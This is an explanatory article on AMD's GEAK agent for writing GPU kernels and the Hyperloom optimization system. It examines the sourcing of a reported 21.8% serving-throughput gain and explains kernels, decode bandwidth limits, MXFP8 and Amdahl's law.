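# AMD's GEAK kernel-writing agent and the reported 21.8% throughput gain

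## GPU kernels, serving speed and AMD's ROCm.AI

GEAK, short for Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels, is an AI agent that the chip maker AMD built to write and tune GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. The agent is a language model that repeatedly edits code and tests it. Since July 2026 AMD has offered GEAK as part of Hyperloom, a larger system that profiles a model in use and keeps the changes that make the whole model faster. Hyperloom is part of ROCm.AI, AMD's set of AI-assisted tools for developers. GEAK is widely reported to have raised serving throughput, the rate at which a running model produces text, by 21.8%.

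### What makes a kernel fast

*HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to program AMD chips, describes kernels as small programs that load data, work on it and write the results back to memory. Thousands of copies run at once. AMD's MI355X, a GPU for data centres, has 256 processors spread over eight small dies in one package. They run tens of thousands of threads, each a single stream of instructions, in groups of 64 that execute each instruction together. Each processor has a small amount of fast memory, each die has a 4-megabyte cache, and all the processors share 288 gigabytes of much slower main memory. Much of the skill in writing a kernel is keeping the arithmetic units busy while data arrives from main memory.

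A kernel design that is fast on one chip can be mediocre on another. The best recent kernels for Nvidia GPUs split their threads into producers, which fetch data, and consumers, which calculate. When Hu and colleagues tried that split on AMD's MI355X, it reached only 80% of peak speed on a matrix multiplication. An AMD chip divides its registers, the fastest storage it has, among the groups of threads in advance, so producers hold registers they barely use and consumers have to work on smaller blocks of the matrix. A schedule in which two groups take turns fetching and calculating matched AMD's hand-written code. Assigning blocks row by row gave a hit rate of only 36% in each die's cache, and a better order made the kernel 19% faster.

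The number format also affects what a kernel has to do. Models increasingly store their weights, the numbers they learned in training, in fewer bits to save memory and time. The MI355X has a peak of 2.5 quadrillion operations a second in the 16-bit format BF16, 5.0 quadrillion in MXFP8 and 10.1 quadrillion in MXFP4. MXFP8 is an 8-bit format in which each block of 32 values shares one scale, and MXFP4 is the 4-bit version. According to AMD's *Posts tagged Optimization*, the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, converts MXFP4 weights to BF16 with a single instruction. The older MI300X has no such instruction, so a kernel that computes in BF16 there must decode every 4-bit weight in software before multiplying it.

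The best kernel also depends on the shape of the matrices. General matrix multiplication, or GEMM, is the operation behind a model's linear layers, and a GEMM kernel works by cutting the matrices into blocks. A block size that suits two large square matrices works poorly when one matrix is only a few columns wide, so engineers keep several versions of the kernel. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes a dispatcher on Meta's own AI chip that picks among several GEMM variants at run time, because different variants suit different shapes and data types.

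Hu and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the fastest AMD kernels came from "a handful of experts" working in raw assembly, the chip's own instruction language, and that this method was slow to extend to new kinds of model. For one attention operation used in training Llama models, AMD's expert-written library reached 30% of the best speed then known on the MI355X. Nvidia's programmers had struggled too, and the first open-source attention kernels to reach the H100 GPU's peak performance came two years after its release.

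That picture is quickly becoming outdated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Anthropic told investors its model Claude Mythos Preview had ported or written almost all the kernels it needed for the MI355X in about three days. Anthropic said the same job would take six to 12 months with older methods. The claim covers prompt processing for one Anthropic model "at a useful level of performance", which may be well short of what the assembly experts aim for.

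### CUDA, ROCm and the languages for AMD kernels

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is nearly two decades old, and much of the world's AI software is written for it. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, an open stack of compilers, libraries and tools. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* dates the first release to April 2016. CUDA code must be converted to run on ROCm, and even then it may keep design choices that suit Nvidia's chips rather than AMD's.

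A programmer who writes kernels for ROCm can work at several levels. Assembly gives the most control over registers and the order of instructions, at the highest cost in labour. Above it are four options that come up constantly in AMD's work on GEAK:

- HIP is AMD's C++ environment for GPU programming. Its compiler produces the assembly, and sometimes blocks choices that the hardware itself would allow.
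- Composable Kernel, or CK, is an AMD library of C++ templates for building performance-critical kernels.
- Triton is a Python-based language in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data and leaves the individual threads to the compiler.
- FlyDSL, which AMD introduced in February 2026, also uses Python but exposes threads, registers and data layout to experts who want the last bit of speed.

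In *FlyDSL*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) present the language as a complement to Triton and a way to avoid the long build times and steep learning curve of template libraries such as CK. Their favorable view is to be expected, since they work on the project. But there is a real trade-off between convenience and speed. Hu and colleagues measured their own 16-bit GEMM kernels at up to three times the speed of Triton's on AMD hardware. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) points out that although a Triton kernel will run on different makes of GPU, it still needs tuning by hand for particular workloads and does not perform equally well everywhere. The choice of language is therefore something to optimize too, and GEAK can work in all four.

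### One request through a model server

A model server, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, is a program that loads a model onto one or more GPUs and answers requests from many users. Benchmark tables give the lengths of prompts and replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They would list a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000 as an input length of 8K and an output length of 1K.

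The server first runs prefill, which processes all 8,000 prompt tokens in parallel, stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, and produces the first token of the reply. Prefill multiplies large matrices together, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs.

Decode follows, producing the rest of the reply one token at a time. Each step has to read the model's entire weights and the KV cache from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which occupies 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 GPU reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. That caps a single user at roughly 145 tokens a second, while the A100's arithmetic units could in principle support something like 10,000 tokens a second.

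Servers close part of that gap by handling many requests together, since one read of the weights can then serve all of them. Concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, also changes the matrix shapes. During decode, one request multiplies each weight matrix by a single column, while 64 requests multiply it by 64 columns, so a kernel tuned for one level of concurrency may not suit another. Adding requests eventually stops helping because each one has its own KV cache that must be read. In tests of Mistral-7B in *SLIM* (2026), throughput levelled off under heavy loads, with memory reads averaging close to 80% of the available bandwidth and often peaking near 100%. Decode took most of the total time in every scenario.

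Large models often need several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among them. Each GPU multiplies its own slice, and then the GPUs exchange partial results. "TP8" in a benchmark table means a split across eight GPUs. The split gives each GPU narrower matrices, and the exchange adds time that a faster matrix multiplication (GEMM) kernel doesn't reduce.

Three measurements describe serving speed. Throughput is the number of tokens the whole server produces per second under a stated load. Time to first token is how long a user waits before the reply begins, and time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) reports all three for the model MiniMax-M3, served in MXFP8 on eight MI355X GPUs with 64 concurrent requests and the same 8K input and 1K output as the example above. Before optimization, the median time to first token was 1,896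 milliseconds and the median time per output token was 51.4 milliseconds. At those speeds, a 1,000-token reply would take about 53 seconds, and 64 simultaneous replies would produce about 1,200 tokens per second, close to the 1,184 AMD measured. After GEAK's changes, the median time to first token fell to 937 milliseconds and the median time per output token to 36.2 milliseconds, while throughput rose 42.2% to 1,683 tokens per second.

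Prefill can matter even though the wait for the first token makes up less than 4% of those 53 seconds. Long prompts can occupy the GPUs for extended periods and interfere with other requests, as *VPP* (2026) describes, so one user's slow prefill can lengthen the gaps between another user's tokens.

### From a faster kernel to a faster server

A model server runs many different kernels, and a large speedup of one of them may barely register in throughput. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the relation. Take the original running time as 1. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of that time and becomes s times faster, its part shrinks to f/s while the remaining 1 − f stays as it was. Hence:

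total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For a fixed amount of work, throughput rises by the same factor as overall speed. AMD compares a 5x improvement on a kernel that takes 2% of GPU time with a 1.15x improvement on a GEMM that accounts for "most of the decode path". The first multiplies throughput by 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/5), a gain of about 1.6%. AMD doesn't quantify "most", but if the GEMM takes 60% of the total time, the second multiplies throughput by 1 / (0.40 + 0.60/1.15), a gain of about 8.5%, or roughly five times as much.

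The share f also limits the possible gain. Making the 2% kernel infinitely fast would raise throughput by only 2.0%. The law is useful for checking reported results. A 21.8% gain requires removing 17.9% of the running time, so a kernel with a smaller share could not produce that gain alone.

The fraction f is the kernel's share of total time, not just of decode time. If the GEMM takes 60% of decode and decode takes 80% of the total, then f is 48% and the gain drops from 8.5% to 6.7%. A profiler's percentage of GPU time can also overstate f, since a GPU sometimes sits idle while the host processor prepares its next task. Longer prompts, more users or a different number of GPUs will also change each kernel's share of the time, so the same new kernel can speed up one server a good deal and another very little.

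### What ROCm.AI contains and when it arrived

ROCm.AI has three parts. AMD Skills are packages of AMD's instructions and workflows that developers add to coding assistants such as Claude, Cursor or Codex. The ROCm CLI, a command-line tool, installs ROCm, diagnoses problems on the machine and starts a model server. Hyperloom does the optimizing by coordinating five components, including GEAK. Vamsi Boppana, who heads AI at AMD, said at the launch that developers otherwise have to get server optimizations, model recipes and environment variables right by hand, possibly write new kernels, and then tune all of it (ITPro, *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai*).

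AMD announced ROCm.AI before all of it was ready. It introduced the package at Advancing AI 2026, its event in San Francisco, on Thursday 23 July, the date of both the keynote and the AMD (2026) press release. The day before, AMD had announced a partnership with Anthropic. AMD said in the ROCm.AI announcement that availability would begin in August, but some parts could be used earlier. Developers could install AMD Skills as a technology preview on 23 July, according to AMD's *ROCm.AI* (2026), and an early Hyperloom release, numbered 1.0.0a1, was available to download in July.

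AMD's *Hyperloom release notes* (2026) date the first stable version, Hyperloom 1.0.0, to 27 August. On 31 August, the trade site IT-Online reported that AMD had declared ROCm.AI generally available with the release of ROCm 10. The ROCm CLI was still a technology preview at that point.

AMD's headline figure for ROCm.AI is an average 3.3x improvement in inference (running trained models) over ROCm 7 on the same hardware. This figure is a poor guide to what Hyperloom or GEAK adds because, according to AMD's footnotes, the serving software also changed. The Kimi-K2.5 test moved from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22, and the GLM-5 test switched from SGLang to a different server, ATOM.

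## Where the 21.8% figure comes from

The figure appears to have reached the press on 25 July 2026, two days after AMD announced ROCm.AI. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that GEAK's learned notes, its stored records of what earlier optimization runs tried and measured, "already log verified end-to-end wins on shipping silicon". The only win it quantifies is a gain of about 21.8% on the MI355X, from a "decode-bound dense-linear rewrite" in the MXFP8 number format, and it gives no further details of that result. It adds that work on a different kind of kernel, the grouped GEMM in mixture-of-experts layers, had stalled at a speedup of around 1.1x.

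By 1 August, a news report had strengthened this claim by adding that SemiAnalysis had independently confirmed the gain and that no human engineer had worked on the kernels. The article supports neither addition.

### A logged result, not a confirmed one

To confirm the gain independently, SemiAnalysis would have had to serve the same model with and without the new kernel and compare the results. Shan and colleagues describe no such test. They could probably have run one, since they use the MI355X daily and their firm operates InferenceX, a public benchmark of serving speed. But their sentence applies "verified" to wins already in GEAK's notes, which most naturally means that GEAK verified them. AMD's *GEAK release notes* (2026) may have added to the confusion by listing "independent verification for every candidate patch" as a feature, when the verifier is another agent inside GEAK.

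The SemiAnalysis article describes specific safeguards against inflated scores, which shows familiarity with AMD's code repositories, and it concludes that the system works. This informed opinion is some evidence that the record is credible, but weaker evidence than a second measurement.

Shan and colleagues don't discuss what human engineers did and what GEAK did in the run behind the 21.8% figure. The claim about the engineers could be true, because GEAK v4 runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in AMD's *Run a GEAK workflow*, users start it in a mode that approves permission requests automatically. That makes an unattended run possible but doesn't show that this run was unattended, and GEAK also draws on optimization recipes that human experts wrote.

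The usual wording, that GEAK raised serving throughput by 21.8%, involves a small inference, because Shan and colleagues wrote "+21.8% e2e" without naming the quantity. Throughput is almost certainly right, because GEAK v4 optimizes for it, and AMD writes throughput gains with a plus sign and latency cuts with a minus sign. If the figure were instead a 21.8% cut in running time, throughput would have risen by 27.9%.

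The primary source is the note itself, which Shan and colleagues summarize but do not reproduce. It may well contain details that their summary omits. AMD's more prominent accounts of GEAK don't supply them. The release notes, dated 17 July, mention example end-to-end reports in the code repository but do not include the 21.8% figure, and neither does the table of end-to-end results in AMD's announcement of GEAK v4. The nearest entry in that table is a 42.2% gain for MiniMax-M3, also in MXFP8 on the MI355X, but AMD attributes that gain to sparse attention kernels rather than a dense linear kernel. No one outside AMD is known to have rerun the 21.8% test.

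### What an MXFP8 dense linear kernel does

A linear layer multiplies the numbers that represent each token by a matrix of weights. In a dense linear layer, every token uses the same matrix. The projections that prepare a token for attention are dense linear layers.

In MXFP8, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. Each weight is stored as an 8-bit number, and multiplying that number by the scale gives approximately the original weight. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.02. A suitable scale is 2⁻¹⁴, so the number to store is 0.02 / 2⁻¹⁴ = 327.68. The nearest value in the 8-bit format is 320, and 320 × 2⁻¹⁴ gives back 0.0195. A block of larger weights gets a larger scale and keeps about the same relative precision. If the whole matrix shared one scale, a few very large weights could make that scale so large that many small weights would be stored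 as numbers close to zero.

Each weight takes 8.25 bits in MXFP8, including its share of the scale, compared with 16 in BF16. A kernel that works on MXFP8 directly therefore reads a little over half as much data.

The MI355X can multiply the 8-bit numbers and apply the scales in hardware. vLLM's documentation describes a Triton kernel that does this without first converting the weights to BF16. On chips that lack the hardware, or when the matrix's inner dimension is not a multiple of 128, vLLM falls back on a kernel that emulates MXFP8 in BF16. A rewrite of an "MXFP8 dense linear" layer could therefore start from either of two quite different kernels, and it would have more room for improvement if the starting kernel was a poor choice.

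Emulation is sometimes faster than the native kernel, though. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by engineers at AMD and the company Embedded LLM, describes how the team tuned MiniMax-M3 on the MI355X. Native MXFP8 linear kernels were faster at low and medium concurrency, but emulation was faster when inputs were long and concurrency was high. The team's final recipe switches to emulation for 8K inputs at a concurrency of 64 or more.

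### Why decode waits for memory

Memory bandwidth can limit decode speed much more than arithmetic does. Suppose a dense layer has a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and serves 64 requests, each producing one token. In MXFP8 the matrix occupies about 69 megabytes. The MI355X has a peak memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second, so reading the matrix takes at least 8.7 microseconds. Multiplying it by 64 tokens takes 8.6 billion operations, or 1.7 microseconds at the chip's peak MXFP8 rate. The arithmetic units would be idle about 80% of the time. Reading and multiplying would take equal time only at roughly 320 tokens per step.

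A kernel that already reads at full bandwidth can't get faster without reading less, but many decode kernels fall well short of full bandwidth, and a rewrite can speed them up. One problem is that AMD's matrix instructions operate on tiles of fixed size, and a handful of tokens may not fill one. *Virtual Dense MFMAs for Skinny GEMM* (2026), from the open-source compiler project IREE, calls a multiplication "skinny" when one matrix has only a few rows.

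There may also be too few tiles to occupy the chip. When eight GPUs share MiniMax-M3, the combined attention projection on each GPU is 1,536 columns wide. For illustration, tiles 128 columns wide would give 12 pieces of work to a chip with 256 processors, and tiles 32 columns wide would give 48. With more processors requesting data at once, the kernel can use more of the available bandwidth. The vLLM work used narrower tiles for decode to create more independent pieces. An earlier change, which used separate settings for inputs with many rows and inputs with few, had already raised throughput by 7.8% to 9.4% on eight GPUs.

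GEAK's rewrite may have done something like this, or it may have replaced a kernel that was converting weights to BF16, since the published description fits either explanation.

### Grouped GEMM and the 1.1x ceiling

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers hold a large set of separate weight matrices, called experts, and a small router network sends each token to a few of them. Shan and colleagues report that recent models use between 4 and 10 experts per token out of 128 to 512. Starting a separate kernel for every expert would waste time, so a grouped GEMM handles them together.

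Mixture-of-experts layers are hard to run efficiently during decode because each expert's weights are used for only a few tokens. For example, if 64 requests each generate one token and the layer sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, there are 512 assignments, or an average of two tokens per expert. If the router chose at random, about 222 experts would receive at least one token, so the GPU would read 222 sets of weights and use each for two or three tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would read one set and use it for all 64.

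Real routers also spread tokens unevenly, and the split changes from step to step. gauravjain's *Grouped GEMM for Imbalanced Experts on Blackwell*, which covers Nvidia hardware, describes how this turns a regular matrix multiplication into an irregular scheduling problem. Prefill is easier than decode because thousands of tokens give most experts a reasonably large batch. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* says the company keeps two kernel configurations for the Kimi models, one for each phase.

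A low ceiling is therefore plausible, since a kernel that spends most of its time reading experts at close to full bandwidth has little room to get faster. Shan and colleagues do not give the reason recorded in GEAK's notes or say whether 1.1x refers to the kernel or the whole server. The kernel is the more natural reading, and in that case the ceiling would limit gains most in large mixture-of-experts models. When AMD profiled Kimi-K2.5, the mixture-of-experts kernel took 88–90% of GPU time. Making a kernel with that share 1.1x faster would raise throughput by about 9%.

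The ceiling is probably not general. AMD reports a 25.4% end-to-end gain for Kimi K2.6 from a new mixture-of-experts kernel on an older chip. If nothing else changed, that kernel would have to be at least 1.25x faster than the one it replaced. Rearranging the work can also help where a faster grouped GEMM is hard to find. MiniMax-M3 has a shared expert that every token uses, and the server originally ran it as a separate dense layer. Moving it into the grouped GEMM raised throughput by 30.2% with one request and 5.6% with 128, according to vLLM.

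### How much of the running time the kernel took

Amdahl's law also works in reverse. If G is the speedup of the whole server, while f is again the kernel's original share of the time and s its own speedup, then:

1/G = 1 − f(1 − 1/s)

f = (1 − 1/G) / (1 − 1/s)

With G = 1.218, the numerator is 0.179, so the change removed 17.9% of the running time. Shan and colleagues do not report s, so the shares in this table are illustrative rather than measured.

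| If the kernel became | it originally took this share of running time |
|---|---|
| 1.25x faster | 89% |
| 1.5x faster | 54% |
| 2x faster | 36% |
| 3x faster | 27% |
| infinitely fast | 18% |

A share of a third to a half is plausible for a model built mainly from dense layers. In AMD's test of one such model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the main GEMM kernel raised throughput by 96%, which means running time fell by 49%.

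The calculation also rules out servers with a profile like Kimi-K2.5's, where everything outside the mixture-of-experts kernel takes only 10–12% of GPU time. If those percentages hold for total running time, eliminating all that other work would raise throughput by less than 14%. The 21.8% gain must have come from a server that spent far more of its time in dense layers, either because its model has more of them or because the original kernel was slow.

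For comparison, the vLLM engineers improved one of MiniMax-M3's kernels by as much as 48.9%, and throughput rose by about 3.3%. This implies that the kernel took about 7% of the total running time if 48.9% is the reduction in its running time, or about 10% if it is the increase in its speed.

These calculations assume that one kernel was the only thing that changed in the server. GEAK v4 also tunes server settings, and if the 21.8% includes a gain from those, the kernel could have had a smaller share than the table suggests.

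### Details missing from the published result

The published sentence gives the chip, the number format, the type of layer and the approximate gain. It omits the model, the load, the baseline, the number of repeats, any accuracy check, the human input and the version of GEAK.

This selection may have an innocent explanation. AMD calls the notes "learned cards", and GEAK v4 files them by kernel class, GPU architecture and regime (the conditions under which the kernel runs). "MXFP8 dense linear", "MI355X" and "decode-bound" fit those headings. Cards are meant to suggest ideas for later searches, possibly on other models, so the original model's name matters less in a card than to someone judging the result.

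For that person, the missing model and load matter because the gain could shrink or vanish under different traffic.

The baseline matters at least as much. At a concurrency of 32, MiniMax-M3's MXFP8 throughput on the MI355X rose from 109.1 tokens per second per GPU in the first working version to 342.4 in the version vLLM described in September. A 21.8% gain over the first version would have raised throughput to only 133. The same gain over the September version would be far more impressive.

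AMD's test harness for GEAK v4 repeats its timed runs and reports the median and spread, so the original note may contain both. Shan and colleagues mark the 21.8% figure as approximate but give no range. A gain this large is unlikely to be all noise, but no one can check whether the figure is precise to a tenth of a percent.

Accuracy has to be tested separately from throughput because a server can be fast while giving wrong answers. At one stage of the MiniMax-M3 work, throughput looked fine, but a fault in moving cached data between GPUs had reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to roughly 0.0008 out of 1. GEAK v4 compares outputs before it accepts a change, but the published sentence reporting the 21.8% gain includes no accuracy score.

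It is also unclear which version of GEAK produced the result, because Shan and colleagues' description mixes two designs. They call GEAK "mini-SWE-agent-based", after a small open-source coding agent that AMD used in version 3. But they also describe learned cards and end-to-end serving tests, which AMD lists only under version 4, a version that runs on Claude Code. These features don't rule out version 3, since AMD's *GEAK V3* mentions a "dynamic memory system" and Hyperloom could have supplied the end-to-end test. The most likely explanation is still that version 4 produced the result and the description of the agent was out of date. AMD's release notes for version 4 appeared only eight days before the article.

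GEAK's code is public, so anyone with a suitable AMD GPU, Claude Code, a model server and a model's weights can test whether version 4 finds gains of this size. Repeating the 21.8% measurement would require the old and new kernels, and the model and load that GEAK used to compare them.

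## How the system finds the kernel worth rewriting

A model server runs many kernels, so GEAK first had to pick out the dense linear kernel whose rewrite led to the reported 21.8% throughput gain. A user can start GEAK directly or through Hyperloom, which runs its own search before calling GEAK.

### The request and the first measurements

A Hyperloom user starts by typing a short description of the job into a coding assistant such as Claude Code. The sample in AMD's *Run a Hyperloom optimization* (2026) specifies a model, the SGLang server, one MI300X GPU, 64 concurrent requests, and 1,024 tokens each for prompt and reply. It sets a goal of at least 10% more throughput and a 24-hour time limit. The assistant launches Hyperloom and checks on it every five minutes. AMD advises users to enter the request lengths of their production traffic. Later profiles and benchmarks use the same load, so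 inaccurate lengths can change which kernel ranks first.

AMD's *Hyperloom* divides the work into five stages: profile, analyze, plan, optimize and validate. Magpie benchmarks the server by running it under the stated load and recording a trace, a log of the kernels that ran and how long each took. IntelliKit is a set of lower-level measuring tools that Magpie and GEAK use to examine individual kernels.

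TraceLens reads the trace and breaks the time down by kernel. It also estimates each kernel's roofline, the best speed that the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow. The 8,192-by-8,192 MXFP8 layer in the earlier example needs at least 8.7 microseconds to read its weights. If the trace showed its kernel taking 13 microseconds, the kernel could be sped up by at most about 1.5x. TraceLens-Agent adds a language model to this library. The agent looks for causes of lost time, such as separate operations that the server could fuse into one kernel, and ranks possible fixes.

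Arbor searches for changes to the server as a whole. It builds a tree of ideas, implements one, benchmarks it and uses the result to choose the next. A stored record of earlier optimization campaigns also guides the search.

The software carries out these stages in six phases, which AMD's *Hyperloom optimization loop* (2026) describes:

- PRELUDE measures baseline throughput and takes the first profile.
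- FRAMEWORK_AGENT looks for patches to the serving software, including unreleased ones, and can repair a setup in which the model fails to start.
- EXPLORE tries server options and environment variables, and can ask specialist agents for source patches.
- KERNEL_AGENT hands the server to GEAK.
- SWEEP tests the optimized server at other concurrencies and request lengths.
- CLOSE writes the report.

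If enough time remains after SWEEP, Hyperloom can return to FRAMEWORK_AGENT and begin another cycle.

Bugs can make this search miss good settings. According to AMD, Hyperloom's check for duplicate configurations ignored which value belonged to which option before version 1.0.0. The check treated a server limited to 128 simultaneous requests of 4,096 tokens as identical to one limited to 4,096 requests of 128 tokens, so Hyperloom skipped whichever came second.

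### A target taken from InferenceX

During PRELUDE, Hyperloom can also look up a competitor's result to beat. Shan and colleagues report that it takes this target from InferenceX, their firm's public benchmark. If the user has not configured a rival GPU, Hyperloom records that there is no target and continues. An earlier version counted the models on which Hyperloom beat InferenceX and posted the score to a Teams or Slack channel.

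The target probably has little direct effect on the choice of kernel, because the ranking comes from the profile. InferenceX influences the choice more through its loads. Its standard tests use prompts of 1K or 8K tokens and replies of 1K, and AMD reports GEAK's end-to-end results at the same lengths. GEAK can also measure performance with InferenceX's own benchmark program. That makes results easier to compare, but it also lets AMD tune a server on the same test later used to score it.

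Shan and colleagues welcome this, arguing that agents trying to beat InferenceX will improve open-source serving for everyone. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the benchmark's influence. The argument is sound to the extent that InferenceX resembles real traffic, but Shan and colleagues concede that its standard tests leave much of a serving system untested because every request is a single turn of random data.

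### Does GEAK share the work with Arbor?

AMD's descriptions of GEAK's role conflict. *Hyperloom* describes GEAK and Arbor as working in parallel, and *What is Hyperloom?* uses similar wording. But according to *GEAK*, a page of the Hyperloom documentation, Hyperloom calls GEAK once and GEAK then "runs the whole optimization loop itself".

AMD's *Kernel optimization execution path* (2026), the documentation closest to the code, outlines the routine that starts the kernel phase. On default settings, the routine runs GEAK and then moves on to SWEEP without starting any other optimizer. Hyperloom goes through its phases in order, so the search over server settings has already finished. GEAK is therefore the only optimizer running in the kernel phase, which is one of six.

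"In parallel" probably loosely describes a division of labour in which Arbor searches the whole server and GEAK works on kernels. The phrase isn't left over from an older release, since AMD's article gives installation instructions for 1.0.0a1, the version in which GEAK became the default owner of the kernel phase. Arbor has probably become part of Hyperloom. AMD reported completing an "Arbor mechanism migration" in version 0.6, and AMD's *Hyperloom components* lists IntelliKit, Magpie, TraceLens and GEAK but not Arbor. EXPLORE now does the kind of search that AMD attributes to Arbor.

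While GEAK controls the kernel phase, Hyperloom doesn't run its separate routines for fusing kernels and for rewriting the communication kernels that combine partial results from several GPUs. An operator can switch to Forge, another optimizer Hyperloom supports, or run the communication routine alone. But on default settings, a server that spends much of its time exchanging data between GPUs may gain little from the kernel phase.

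### What passes between Hyperloom and GEAK

Hyperloom and GEAK communicate through two JSON files, which AMD's *GEAK external orchestrator contract (interface/run_e2e.py)* (2026) specifies. Hyperloom writes handoff.json, which contains the model's location, the server software, the number of GPUs, the load and the best settings from EXPLORE. GEAK returns result.json, which contains throughput before and after, the outcome of a check on the model's output, the accepted kernels and the location of a script that starts the optimized server. In AMD's sample files, throughput rises 4.4%, from 1,485.4 to 1,551.4 tokens per second. If GEAK finds no improvement, it returns the status "no_gain", which Hyperloom treats as a normal result.

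When GEAK runs under Hyperloom, it starts from Hyperloom's best settings and skips its own settings search, so its gain is measured against a server Hyperloom has already tuned. If the 21.8% result was from such a run, the gain more likely came from the kernel alone. Shan and colleagues don't say whether Hyperloom was involved.

The handoff can also include details of Hyperloom's benchmark, such as the number of prompts and the random seed. AMD warns that if one program uses fixed request lengths and the other uses variable ones, their measurements can differ by roughly 10–15%, which is more than the total gain in the sample files.

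### The phases inside GEAK

GEAK's end-to-end program, e2e_workflow, has its own sequence of phases, all of which run by default when a user starts GEAK directly. This table summarizes the phases that AMD's *GEAK pipeline* (2026) describes up to the replacement of kernels.

| Phase | Agent responsible | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Director | Model, server software and load | Isolated working folder, baseline throughput and noise band |
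| Profile | Profiler | Running server under the load | Ranked list of kernels, with prefill and decode kept apart |
| Strategize | System Architect | Ranked list | A route for each kernel |
| ConfigSweep | Config Tuner | Server settings | Accepted settings and a new profile |
| HeadKernel | Kernel Extractor, Op Benchmarker and Integrator | Heaviest GEMM and attention kernels | A standalone test for each, and a faster kernel where GEAK finds one |
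| Milestone | Kernel Extractor and Integrator, with GEAK's kernel-writing agents | Remaining kernels that GEAK can edit | Further replacements and new profiles |

An ordinary JavaScript program controls the order of the phases, the budgets and the stopping rules. AMD says in *What is GEAK?* (2026) that the system uses language models only where the work calls for judgment, and that this makes runs reliable and reproducible. Although the program applies the same rules on every run, a model may still judge the same profile differently from one run to the next.

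Setup checks which GPU, profiler and serving software are present, then measures the baseline. The Profiler waits until the server has handled some requests, so that one-off start-up work doesn't distort the trace. It combines operation names and matrix shapes from a PyTorch trace with durations from AMD's hardware profiler. Under Hyperloom, the Profiler builds its list from TraceLens's existing analysis if there is one. That analysis needs to be recent because EXPLORE may have changed the server since the first profile. AMD says that Hyperloom has always given GEAK a fresh analysis since version 0.8.

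The System Architect then assigns each kernel to one of four routes. It can look for a better setting, treat the kernel as a head kernel, put it in the queue of editable kernels, or trace the delay to the host processor. It uses the last route when the GPU is waiting for instructions and a faster kernel would not help.

In HeadKernel, the Kernel Extractor captures the real matrix shapes and reference outputs from the server and turns them into a test that runs without the server. The Op Benchmarker uses this test to compare existing versions of the operation. AMD's *GEAK compatibility matrix* (2026) lists several sources for these versions, including AMD's matrix libraries, hipBLASLt and rocBLAS, and its library of tuned AI kernels, AITER. GEAK can then write a new kernel or improve an existing one. Milestone applies a similar process to the smaller kernels.

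### Why settings come before code

Testing a new setting takes little work because the Config Tuner can restart the server with a different attention backend or scheduling limit and measure the effect, without anyone writing or checking new code. GEAK allows six kernel-optimization tasks by default, and the settings sweep doesn't count towards that limit.

The order also prevents wasted work, because switching to a different attention backend replaces the attention kernel, and any time GEAK had spent rewriting the original would be lost. A setting can also change how much kernels matter without replacing them. HIP graphs, for example, let the server launch a recorded sequence of kernels together, which reduces the gaps between them. Kernels then account for more of the remaining time, so speeding one up has a larger effect on throughput.

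GEAK's sweep tries switches one at a time and builds on each one that helps, but it would discard a switch that helps only alongside another. AMD's *Optimize your own Hyperloom workload* (2026) describes the same problem with changes to code. Moving a calculation out of a loop may bring no gain by itself but allow a cache to work. A search that rejects the move will then test the cache without it, where the cache can't help, and reject that too. For custom workloads, Hyperloom avoids this by recording which changes depend on each other and testing them together.

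### Ranking four invented kernels

GEAK ranks kernels by a simple product:

priority = pct_gpu_time × achievable_speedup

The first term comes from the profile, and the second is an estimate of how many times faster the kernel could become. AMD's *GEAK API reference* (2026) gives a default threshold of 5% of GPU time for both head kernels and editable kernels.

The profile below is invented. It assumes the GPU is always busy, so a share of GPU time is also a share of running time. Many small kernels take the remaining 12.4%. The last column, share × (1 − 1/speedup), is the fraction of running time that the improvement would remove. It follows from Amdahl's law and isn't part of AMD's rule.

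| Kernel | Share of GPU time | Achievable speedup | Priority | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense GEMM | 50% | 1.25x | 62.5 | 10.0% |
| Attention | 24% | 2x | 48.0 | 12.0% |
| Normalization | 9% | 1.5x | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Sampling | 4.6% | 2x | 9.2 | 2.3% |

Sampling falls below the threshold and is excluded. Of the remaining three, the dense GEMM has the highest priority, so GEAK would start there.

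Suppose it achieves the full 1.25x. The GEMM's time falls from 50 units to 40 and the total from 100 to 90, which raises throughput by 11.1%. Every other kernel now takes a larger share of a smaller total. If the improved GEMM has only another 1.05x to give, a new profile looks like this:

| Kernel | Share of GPU time | Achievable speedup | Priority | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 26.7% | 2x | 53.3 | 13.3% |
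| Dense GEMM | 44.4% | 1.05x | 46.7 | 2.1% |
| Normalization | 10.0% | 1.5x | 15.0 | 3.3% |
| Sampling | 5.1% | 2x | 10.2 | 2.6% |

Attention now ranks first, and sampling has crossed the threshold without becoming any slower. With the old profile, GEAK would have kept ignoring sampling. A real server can also change in less predictable ways, which is another reason to measure again. For instance, a new kernel might need its data in a different layout, so the server would have to add a conversion step.

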